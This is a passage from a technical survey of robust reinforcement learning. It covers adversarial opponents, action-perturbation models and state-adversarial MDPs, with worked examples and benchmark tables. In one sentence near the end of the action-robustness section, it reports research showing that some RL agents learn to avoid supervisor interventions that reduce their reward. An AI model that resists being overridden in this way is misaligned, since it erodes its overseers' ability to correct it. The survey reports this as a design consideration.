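A better starting point can also fail if the agent trains for too long against one opponent. At $K=-6.6$, the opponent has a finite best response, $L=-2.56$. If $L$ then stays fixed while the agent improves, $K$ moves toward −2.92, where the multiplier again reaches 1. The agent's cost falls throughout this move because a larger state increases the opponent's penalty. At $K=-2.92$, the agent depends on the opponent to keep the state from growing. Without the opponent, the multiplier would be 1.38 and the state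 would grow by 38% per step.

Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule reaches the equilibrium, which here is $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$. The opponent trains to its best response, the agent takes one small step, and the two repeat this. The agent must start from a controller against which the opponent's best response is finite, which randomly initialized networks do not ensure. In the simulated robot tasks, unlike in this example, the forces are capped, carry no penalty, and act only until the episode ends. RARL therefore cannot diverge in exactly this way on those tasks, although an agent can still come to depend on its opponent.

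### Learning to cancel one opponent

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while its opponent supplies a wind from the north or the south. Suppose the wind pushes sideways with a force of 1, leaning into the wind cancels a force of 1, and the robot's loss is the square of the net sideways force.

| Robot's stance | No wind | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
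|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning north | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Upright | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaning south | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the opponent always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and its loss is 0. Its loss rises to 1 when the wind stops, and to 4 when a new opponent blows from the south. If the robot and opponent keep training in alternation, the opponent switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south, and the opponent switches back. The robot never settles on standing upright, which has the lowest worst-case loss.

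A randomized opponent of the usual kind doesn't solve the problem either, because it draws fresh noise at every step. A hundred gusts of size 1 in random directions typically add up to about 10, whereas a steady wind adds up to 100. The robot needs an opponent that picks a direction at random and keeps it for a whole episode. In game theory, this is a mixed strategy, and the objective becomes

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right],$$

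where $p$ and $q$ are probability distributions over the agent's and the opponent's policies, and $h$ is the agent's return. If each wind blows in half the episodes, leaning has an average loss of 2 and standing upright a loss of 1, so the robot learns to stand upright.

### Populations and herds

Vinitsky and colleagues approximate a mixed strategy with a population of opponents. Each episode uses one of them, drawn at random, and each opponent learns only from its own episodes. They differ only because they start from different random weights and see different experience. (These opponents add their output to the agent's actions instead of pushing on chosen body parts.)

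The researchers then swapped opponents between training runs. Agents trained against one opponent scored well against it but very poorly against opponents from other runs. Agents trained against three opponents did well against both their own opponents and those from other runs. Because the new opponents might have been weaker, the researchers also tested the agents with altered friction on different parts of the body. The table gives average returns over eight such tests and ten training runs.

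| Task | No opponent | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population clearly helped on Hopper but made almost no difference on Ant. In separate tests used for tuning, training against one opponent lowered Hopper's return from 1,182 to 1,094. The researchers suggest that RARL did better in 2017 because Pinto and colleagues chose the forces' locations by hand. Domain randomization did badly on HalfCheetah because its friction range included very slippery floors, and the agent learned to do well on those but worse on the rest. With a different range, domain randomization was the most robust method.

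On Hopper, using more than three opponents brought no further improvement. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each opponent in a larger population received less training.

Averaging over a population also gives weak opponents as much influence as strong ones. Dong and colleagues therefore train against only the worst few opponents in a population they call a herd. Before each update, they estimate the agent's return against each of the $m$ opponents. They update only the $k$ opponents against which the agent's return is lowest, then train the agent on its average return against the $k$ worst. Setting $k=m$ gives the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, and with $k=1$ the objective has the same solution as RARL's. On Hopper, updating the whole herd instead of the worst $k$ gave a much less robust agent.

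Dong and colleagues also argue that a small herd is enough to approximate the worst opponent. Their first theorem does not establish this, because it gives only a minimum size for a sufficiently varied herd. Their second theorem assumes that a randomly drawn opponent is reasonably likely to be close to the worst one, which is unlikely to hold when an opponent has thousands of weights.

### Restraining the opponent

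Huang, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while an opponent controlled the speed of another car (*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, 2022). Under the zero-sum objective, the opponent soon learned to block the lane, and the merging car learned only to drive to the end of the ramp.

They changed the opponent's objective to

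$$\alpha\,\mathbb E[-R]+(1-\alpha)\,V^*,$$

where $R$ is the agent's return and $V^*$ is the highest return that any agent could achieve against this opponent. The researchers estimate $V^*$ by training a second agent. At $\alpha=1$ this is the zero-sum game. At $\alpha=0.5$ the opponent maximizes the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best achievable, so it gains nothing by blocking the road for everyone. The merging car then learned to cross quickly to the far lane.

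Huang and colleagues also treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the opponent responds. The agent's gradient includes a term for how the opponent's best response $\psi^*$ will change with the agent's weights $\theta$:

$$\frac{d f}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

In the wind example, a robot that accounts for this term stays upright because it anticipates that the wind will turn if the robot leans. The term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. In a simulated moon landing with delayed controls, agents were fragile at $\alpha=0$, robust at 0.4 and 0.5, and overly cautious at 0.6 and 1.

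Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, discourages large forces by training the opponent to maximize the ratio of the agent's total cost to the total squared force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. An opponent could also make this ratio large by applying almost no force, since the random starting position causes some cost anyway. The algorithm weakens this incentive by adding 1 to the quantities it divides by.

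The experiments trained 20 agents per method to balance pendulums on a cart. With a constant sideways force of 4 on a double pendulum, CoDRA's agents let it fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for five other methods, including RARL. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses, but its average cost over these combinations was not significantly lower than that of agents trained with random forces. On a single pendulum, CoDRA was not significantly better than the best alternative on any measure, and its cost without disturbances was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL.

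Wu and colleagues instead discourage the opponent from attacking an agent that is already in trouble. Their method, RACER, gives the opponent a reward of $-(r+R(s))$, where $r$ is the agent's reward and $R(s)$ is a measure of risk, such as how far the torso has dropped below a safe height. RACER also modifies soft actor-critic, which learns two value estimates and uses the lower one. The estimates diverge under attack, which makes the lower one too pessimistic, so RACER adds a penalty on their disagreement. The evidence for this penalty is weak. Average scores on all four tasks rose with a penalty weight of 0.0001, fell with 0.001 and rose again with 0.01, which looks like noise from only five training runs per setting.

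### Alternatives to a single trained opponent

Parameswaran Kamalaruban and colleagues proposed a way to approximate mixed strategies without keeping a population. Their 2020 method uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. For the agent's weights $\theta$,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. The opponent's weights follow the same rule with the gradient reversed. The weights keep moving instead of settling at one point, and they spend more time where the objective is better, so training draws samples from a distribution over policies.

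Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the force-applying opponent with a formula. Their method, RAPO, uses a KL uncertainty set of radius $\rho$. For this set, the identity that Ghosh and colleagues use simplifies to a search over one number, $\eta$:

$$\min_{\text{KL}(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E_{\hat P}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\rho}{\eta}\right\}.$$

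The first term on the right is the entropic risk measure with risk parameter $\eta$. For the risky action that yields 10 with probability 0.9, the best $\eta$ at a radius of 0.154 is 0.135. The formula then gives 8.14 − 1.14 = 7, the same worst case as before. RAPO trains a network to predict $\eta$ for each situation.

A deterministic simulator produces only one next state, so there is nothing to reweight. Kim and Sreenath therefore run each action in several simulators with different physical parameters. They weight each simulator in proportion to $e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ is the agent's estimated value in that simulator, so simulators with lower values get more weight. This is a gradual version of EPOpt's rule of training only on the worst simulators.

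RAPO was tested on a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random forces up to twice as strong as those in training.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Error in the harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
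| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

In the harder test, RARL did better than plain PPO but worse than domain randomization. The errors exclude flights that crashed, so they understate the differences between RAPO and the other methods.

### Tests against newly trained opponents

The tests of the Stackelberg method, CoDRA and RAPO used altered physical conditions, delays, or constant or random forces. They therefore give little evidence of how those agents would perform against an opponent that had learned their weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues used a harder test by exchanging opponents between runs, but those opponents had learned to exploit a different agent from the one being tested.

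Pinto and colleagues trained new opponents against already trained agents, and RARL's agents withstood them better than TRPO's. Dong and colleagues repeated this test with ten new opponents per agent. Each cell below gives the normalized return without disturbance, then the return against the new opponents.

| Task | No opponent in training | RARL | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78, 0.42 | 0.79, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.84 |
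| HalfCheetah | 0.77, 0.16 | 0.72, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.87, 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85, 0.36 | 0.84, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.84, 0.68 |

RARL gave some protection on Hopper and almost none on the other two tasks. The herd gave much more protection on all three, although its agents still lost 40% of their undisturbed return on HalfCheetah.

Wu and colleagues froze each agent and trained an opponent against it. Two of the methods they compared make the training opponent more dangerous in stages. CAT increases its strength, and QARL makes its choices less random. The scores are averages over five training runs.

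| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| Langevin dynamics | 233 | 135 | 227 | 238 |
| CAT | 229 | 144 | 193 | 301 |
| QARL | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| RACER | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead over the next best method is always less than 1.5 standard errors, so five runs are too few to confirm that it is better. RARL scores higher than CAT and Langevin dynamics on all four tasks. QARL scores noticeably higher than RARL only on Cheetah-Run, and that difference could also be due to chance.

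## Robustness to altered actions

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues proposed two models in which an adversary alters the agent's own commands. Unlike RARL, where the adversary pushes on the robot's body, these models don't require a simulator that can apply such forces or a designer who decides where they act. In both models, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much control the adversary has, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the most harmful adversary.

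### Two ways of losing control

In the probabilistic model, the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the executed action has the distribution

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a|s).$$

In the noisy model, which applies to continuous actions such as torques, the adversary interferes at every step but only partly. The agent picks $a$, the adversary picks $\bar a$, and the machine executes

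$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, the agent chooses a torque of 1 and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic model, the motor delivers 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy model, it always delivers 0.8. Tessler and colleagues compare the first kind of disturbance to a sudden shove and the second to a steady force, such as extra weight.

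As the first section mentioned, the probabilistic model is a robust MDP. For each action $b$ that the adversary might choose in state $s$, its uncertainty set contains the model

$$P_b(s'|s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'|s,a)+\alpha P(s'|s,b),\qquad r_b(s,a)=(1-\alpha)r(s,a)+\alpha r(s,b),$$

along with all mixtures of these models. The set is rectangular because the adversary chooses $b$ separately in each state. Every transition model in it lies within a total-variation distance of $\alpha$ from the nominal one. But the set is smaller than a total-variation ball of that radius, since the adversary can cause only what some action of the agent could cause.

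The worst-case value then satisfies

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The agent's choice affects only the first term, and the action with the highest $Q$ maximizes that term whatever the adversary does. The agent therefore never needs to randomize.

In the noisy model, the two actions combine before they affect the environment, so the most harmful $\bar a$ depends on $a$. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward of $\tilde a^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary's most harmful choice is −1, and the agent earns $0.8^2=0.64$. If the agent chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, it earns at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary doesn't know which action to counter. In the probabilistic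 model, always choosing 1 is optimal in this example and earns 0.9.

### A path along an edge

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a five-step path along an edge, for a return of 10, or by a risk-free detour, for a return of 7. A takeover at any step of the path sends the robot over the edge, for a return of 0. There is no discounting.

At $\alpha=0.05$, the edge path is worth $10\times0.95^5=7.7$, so the robot takes it. At $\alpha=0.1$, working backward from the goal with the equation above gives $0.9\times10+0.1\times0=9$ before the last step, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9 at the start, so the robot takes the detour. The best plan switches from the edge path to the detour at about $\alpha=0.069$.

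These values hold only if whatever takes over always chooses the worst possible action. If only a quarter of takeovers sent the robot over the edge and the rest did no harm, the path would have a value of 8.8 at $\alpha=0.1$, and the detour would be needlessly cautious.

The noisy model can give a different answer for the same path, because an agent can compensate for a small, constant interference but not for a step on which it has no control. Suppose a steering command of −1 points toward the edge and 1 points away from it, and the robot falls only if the executed command is below 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, a steady command of 0.12 cancels the adversary's strongest push, since 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.1 is just above 0. The path is then still worth 10, provided it has some room on its inner side.

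### From policy iteration to deep networks

For small problems with known transition probabilities, Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic model by policy iteration:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver works.
2. Compute the value of each state under the mixture of the two policies.
3. In each state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest reward plus discounted next value.
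4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

A soft version moves the adversary only a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward its new policy. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds at $\eta=1$ and 459 at $\eta=0.1$. Tessler and colleagues expect the soft version to tolerate estimation errors better, but do not prove it. In the noisy model, step 3 becomes a small max-min game in each state, so their proof for the simple update does not apply.

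Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, arrived at the same equation as a one-line change to Q-learning, the table-based algorithm that preceded DQN. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent adjusts its estimate toward

$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s',a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s',a)\right].$$

The agent can learn this way without experiencing a takeover, because it already estimates the values of its own bad actions. Klima and colleagues also allow controllers that are not hostile. For a random fault, they replace the minimum over actions with an average.

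The deep version by Tessler and colleagues extends DDPG. It has one network for the agent, one for the adversary, and a third that estimates the value of their joint behavior. Training moves the agent's network toward actions with high estimated value and the adversary's toward actions with low estimated value. The agent gets ten updates for each adversary update in the probabilistic model and one in the noisy model. The agent and adversary networks are both deterministic, so they may miss the best policy in the noisy model.

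### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tuned their method on Hopper, with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and five training runs per setting. They tested the agents with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its performance showed no clear pattern as $\alpha$ varied, and small changes to the settings could have large effects.

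They then used the settings chosen on Hopper for other MuJoCo tasks, varying the body mass and the probability that a random action replaced the agent's own. Both versions beat plain DDPG on most tasks, even without any disturbance. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than plain DDPG. One explanation they offer is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all.

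Some of the improvement in tests without disturbances may come from better exploration. The probabilistic version outperformed DDPG on Hopper even without the usual exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's actions also helped the agent explore. When the agent collected its experience without the adversary, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of its own. The robustness tests used random actions and changed masses, so they do not show how the agents would perform against an adversary trained to defeat them.

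### How much experience the probabilistic model needs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, asked how many training episodes are enough to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Their algorithm, ARRLC, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every $Q(s,a)$. The agent chooses the action with the highest upper estimate, but with probability $\alpha$ the algorithm simulates a takeover by executing the action with the lowest lower estimate instead. The gap between the two estimates at the starting state bounds how far the current policy is from the best one.

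With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy within $\delta$ of the best worst-case return needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\delta^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming a small $\delta$. This matches the lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, so robustness to takeovers adds nothing to the order of the cost. General algorithms for two-player games need more, by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. A version of the method that does not estimate transition probabilities has a bound proportional to $H^5$.

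This is a much better position than that of an agent learning to withstand unknown dynamics, which may never see the dangerous transitions in training. A takeover only makes the agent do something it could have done itself, so the agent can try the harmful action and observe what follows. Still, for a grid with 48 cells, 4 actions and 100 steps, the formula gives 192 million episodes for an accuracy of 1, before constant factors.

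Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on an inverted pendulum and on a grid of this size where the shortest route runs along a cliff. They trained with $\alpha=0.2$ and then replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or with a fixed harmful one, such as a step toward the cliff. ARRLC received much more total reward than a similar non-robust algorithm and learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues.

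### Estimating the worst case without an adversary network

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study an adversary that adds an error $\delta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ to each coordinate of the action. They do not train a network to choose the error. Instead, they learn a second value function that assumes the worst error at every future step:

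$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\right]\right]$$

A few gradient steps approximate the minimum, which is the worst-case value. The algorithm then trains the policy to maximize a weighted sum of the ordinary value and the worst-case value, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary value. When the gradients for the two goals conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other.

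The table shows results for versions built on TD3. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest attack tried. For the two 2019 methods by Tessler and colleagues, each figure is the higher of the two methods' scores.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | 2019 methods | Worst-case value (OA-TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548, 719 | 5,330, 2,130 | 705, 56 | 6,228, 2,853 |
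| Walker2d | 3,953, 740 | 3,830, 1,064 | 2,616, 1,070 | 4,725, 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155, 621 | 2,887, 778 | 2,865, 806 | 3,618, 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745, 2,941 | 11,167, 2,902 | 1,461, 676 | 12,088, 3,228 |

The 2019 methods did far worse here than in their original tests. On Ant and HalfCheetah, their nominal return was more than 80% below TD3's, and their return under attack was also lower. TD3 is a stronger baseline than DDPG, but that alone can hardly explain a score of 705 on Ant. A more likely explanation is that training against an action adversary is sensitive to its settings, as the failure on InvertedPendulum already suggested.

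OA-TD3 has the highest score in every cell, but its advantage under the strongest attack is uncertain. If the reported margins are standard errors, as in the paper's PPO experiments, its lead over the agent trained with simple random noise is never much more than one standard error. The gap was clearer under a weaker attack, which minimizes the ordinary value estimate. On Ant, OA-TD3 scored 4,928 under this attack and the noise-trained agent scored 3,283. The PPO version also raised the return on Hopper under the strongest attack, from 1,473 to 2,575.

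Even OA-TD3 lost between 54% and 75% of its nominal return under the strongest attack. That attack chooses errors using the same kind of worst-case value function used in training. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning might find more damaging errors.

### Attacks on actions and observations together

A real machine can have a biased sensor and a faulty motor at the same time. Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents against an adversary that alters both. It rescales each coordinate of the observation by up to a set percentage and adds a bounded error to the action. (Rescaling cannot change a coordinate whose value is zero, so this observation attack is weaker than one that adds errors.)

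In the naive design, the adversary is one network that outputs all the errors at once. Erdem and Üre found that this adversary concentrated on observations and neglected actions. Their alternative, ASA-PPO, gives the adversary's network two outputs. The first produces the observation error, and the second takes that error as an input when producing the action error.

The table gives returns on three simulated tasks under the naive attack, then under the balanced one.

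| Agent trained against | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 734, 193 | 249, 15 | 731, 518 |
| Action adversary | 197, 793 | 31, 17 | 593, 880 |
| Observation adversary | 913, 441 | 486, 12 | 787, 720 |
| The kind of mixed adversary used in the test | 920, 922 | 877, 798 | 906, 915 |

Under the naive attack, agents trained against an observation adversary did much better than those trained against an action adversary, as expected if the attack worked mainly through observations. Under the balanced attack, the agents trained against an action adversary did better on two tasks, and both kinds of agent failed on FingerSpin. Robustness to one kind of error is apparently weak evidence of robustness to the other.

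In the bottom row, each mixed defense faces its own kind of attacker, so the scores don't show which defense is better. Tests with a single type of attack are more informative. Among these tests, the largest difference was on PendulumSwingup under observation attacks, where the agent trained against the balanced adversary scored 932 and the one trained against the naive adversary scored 679. The other differences were at most 59 points.

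The word "balance" can also mislead by suggesting a trade-off. The adversary has separate limits for observations and actions, so attacking one does not reduce how much it can attack the other. An ideal adversary would use whatever combination did the most harm, so the naive adversary neglects actions because it has failed to learn the best attack.

### Which failures these models describe

The probabilistic model suits brief, unpredictable losses of control, such as when a motor occasionally misfires or a second controller sometimes takes over. Liu and colleagues add the example of medical advice, where a patient may skip a dose or take too much.

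The worst-case assumption suits a human supervisor less well if the supervisor intervenes to help. On the edge path, a person who took the controls would steer away from the drop, so planning for a hostile takeover would send the robot on a pointless detour. The framework of Klima and colleagues can represent a helpful supervisor by replacing the minimum with the supervisor's likely behavior. A supervisor's interventions also affect what the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that some common algorithms ignore such interventions, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward. The choice of algorithm therefore matters to a designer who wants the agent to accept being overridden.

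Both models represent lasting faults poorly. In the probabilistic model, takeovers at different steps are independent, so at $\alpha=0.1$ a fault that persists for 20 steps has a probability of $10^{-20}$. The noisy model includes a motor stuck at 80% of its commanded torque, since an adversary with $\alpha=0.2$ can always choose zero. But this adversary can also reverse direction at every step, so the agent has to guard against that too.

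Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, address this by also limiting how much the error can change from one step to the next. They usually set this second limit to a fifth of the first, so the adversary needs ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. The restriction rules out some attacks, so it cannot make the true worst case worse. But Liang and colleagues argue that it can make a trained adversary more harmful in practice, because the adversary has fewer attacks to search through.

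A change in mass or damping lasts for the whole episode and may have effects that no altered action can reproduce. Erdem and Üre varied both from a quarter to twice their normal values. Agents trained on mixed attacks coped with mild changes, but at the extremes their returns fell more sharply than those of agents trained on one type of attack. Randomizing mass and damping during training, and giving the policy memory so it can infer them, addresses such changes more directly.

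## Perturbed observations: the formal model and the attacks used as tests

An adversary that falsifies observations can change what the agent does without directly controlling its motors. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a false observation as a change to the agent's policy. In each state, the adversary can choose among the actions that the agent would take in nearby states.

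### The state-adversarial MDP

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave this setting its standard formal model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. In robot tasks, $B(s)$ usually contains every reading within the budget $\varepsilon$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one report from this set. Each step has three parts:

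1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and reports $\hat s=\nu(s)$.
2. The agent draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$.
3. The environment produces the reward and the next state from $a$ and the true state $s$.

The function $\nu$ depends only on the current true state and stays the same over time. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also allows the adversary to randomize its reports, but this gives it no advantage against a fixed policy without memory.

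For such a policy, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s),\ s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

The report $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state.

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the worst-case value from any starting values. Like the robust Bellman operator, this operation is a contraction because discounting shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its size, and taking the minimum over reports cannot widen it.

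This equation evaluates a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder than in a robust MDP with a rectangular set, where the agent can choose its action separately in each state. In an SA-MDP, the agent's response to a report applies in every true state that the adversary can disguise with that report, so a change that helps in one of those states may do harm in another.

### Why no policy may be best everywhere

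Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move". The reward is 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. The adversary may report any of the three states at any time. The table gives worst-case returns by starting state. The last row is an addition to their example.

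| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (best without an adversary) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

A deterministic policy that uses both actions earns nothing, because the adversary can always report a state in which the agent would pick the unrewarded action. Choosing by coin flip earns 50 from every state, because the agent ignores the adversary's reports. "Always stay" and "always move" each earn less than the coin flip from at least one of the three states. In an ordinary MDP, however, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random policy from every state.

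The example also has no policy that is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would always have to stay there. If it ever moved when state 1 was reported, the adversary could report state 1 in states 2 and 3 and lower their value. The policy must therefore stay whatever is reported, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where choosing by coin flip earns 50.

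A designer can still look for the policy with the highest worst-case return averaged over the likely starting states, but the best policy depends on where the agent starts. Always staying is best from state 2 or 3, while the best policy without memory from state 1 stays with a probability of about 0.9.

An agent with memory can do better. If it knows it starts in state 1, it can move once and then stay forever, ignoring all reports, and earn the full return of 100.

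### If a false report never changes the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that such examples are unusual. Extending a 2024 conference paper, they restrict the adversary to reports that leave the best action unchanged:

$$B^*(s)=\left\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\right\}$$

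Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts optimally afterward and nothing is perturbed. The result is an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). In the ring of three states, the adversary could still disguise states 2 and 3, where staying is best, as each other, but could not disguise either as state 1.

Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy in every state. It takes a best action whatever the adversary reports, so attacks do not lower its return. No other policy can do better in the worst case, because the adversary may always report the true state, so a policy's worst-case return is at most its nominal return, and the ordinary optimal policy already has the highest nominal return. In principle, then, robustness does not require giving up any nominal return.

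Computing this policy with the adversary included is less simple. Li and colleagues update the values with

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat s'\in B(s')}Q\Big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\Big)\right].$$

The agent takes the action that looks best at the reported state, but that action's value depends on the true state. A tiny change in $Q$ can switch which action looks best and so cause a large change in value. The update is therefore not a contraction, and in general it may fail to converge. In the restricted model, if rewards and transitions vary smoothly, repeating the update brings $Q$ within a distance of $Q^*$ proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

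### How realistic the restriction is

Li and colleagues argue that the restriction makes a negligible difference in complex tasks. They prove that a state can have a neighbor with a different best action only if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of a tie between two equally good actions or of a discontinuity in $Q^*$. They estimate the share of such states at roughly $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state coordinates, and treat ties as practically absent.

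The estimate of $\varepsilon^d$ holds if the ties are a finite number of isolated points, which is the case the paper's appendix proves, but usually they are not. If values vary continuously and the state space is connected, the values of pushing left and pushing right must be equal somewhere between a region where left is best and one where right is best. These ties typically form a surface that divides the space. For example, if the state has ten coordinates that each run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the states within reach of a flat dividing surface can fill 10% of the space, while those within reach of a single point fill one ten-billionth of it.

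An agent may also spend much of its time near such a surface. For example, when it balances a pole by pushing left or right, the best push changes direction near the upright position, where the agent tries to keep the pole.

A better argument for their conclusion doesn't need the restriction. When two actions have nearly equal values, choosing the wrong one loses little. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, a false report can make the optimal policy lose at most $2L\varepsilon$ in one step and $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore nearly robust wherever small differences between states have small consequences. The bound guarantees little on a path along an edge, where $L$ is very large, or over long horizons, since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

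The restriction is most plausible for images. Li and colleagues show perturbed frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the ball or the traffic is visibly in the same place, so a perfect player would make the same move. The restriction is much less plausible for a robot's joint sensors, because a shifted reading can be the correct reading for a different posture.

Their theory also assumes a finite set of actions. With continuous torques, the best action usually changes slightly whenever the posture changes. The restricted adversary could then report only postures for which the best torques are exactly the same, so it would be much weaker than the adversaries used in MuJoCo tests.

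Even if one policy is both optimal and robust, training may not find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary training with training against the worst adversary. In a small ISA-MDP, worst-case training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy that no small change could improve. On four MuJoCo tasks, worst-case training produced more robust agents, but their nominal return was 32% to 72% lower. They suggest that a strong adversary sharply lowers the return of fragile policies, which can prevent training from gradually improving a mediocre robust policy into a good one.

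### Holding one side fixed

The full problem becomes easier if either the agent or the adversary stays fixed, and later training methods build on both cases.

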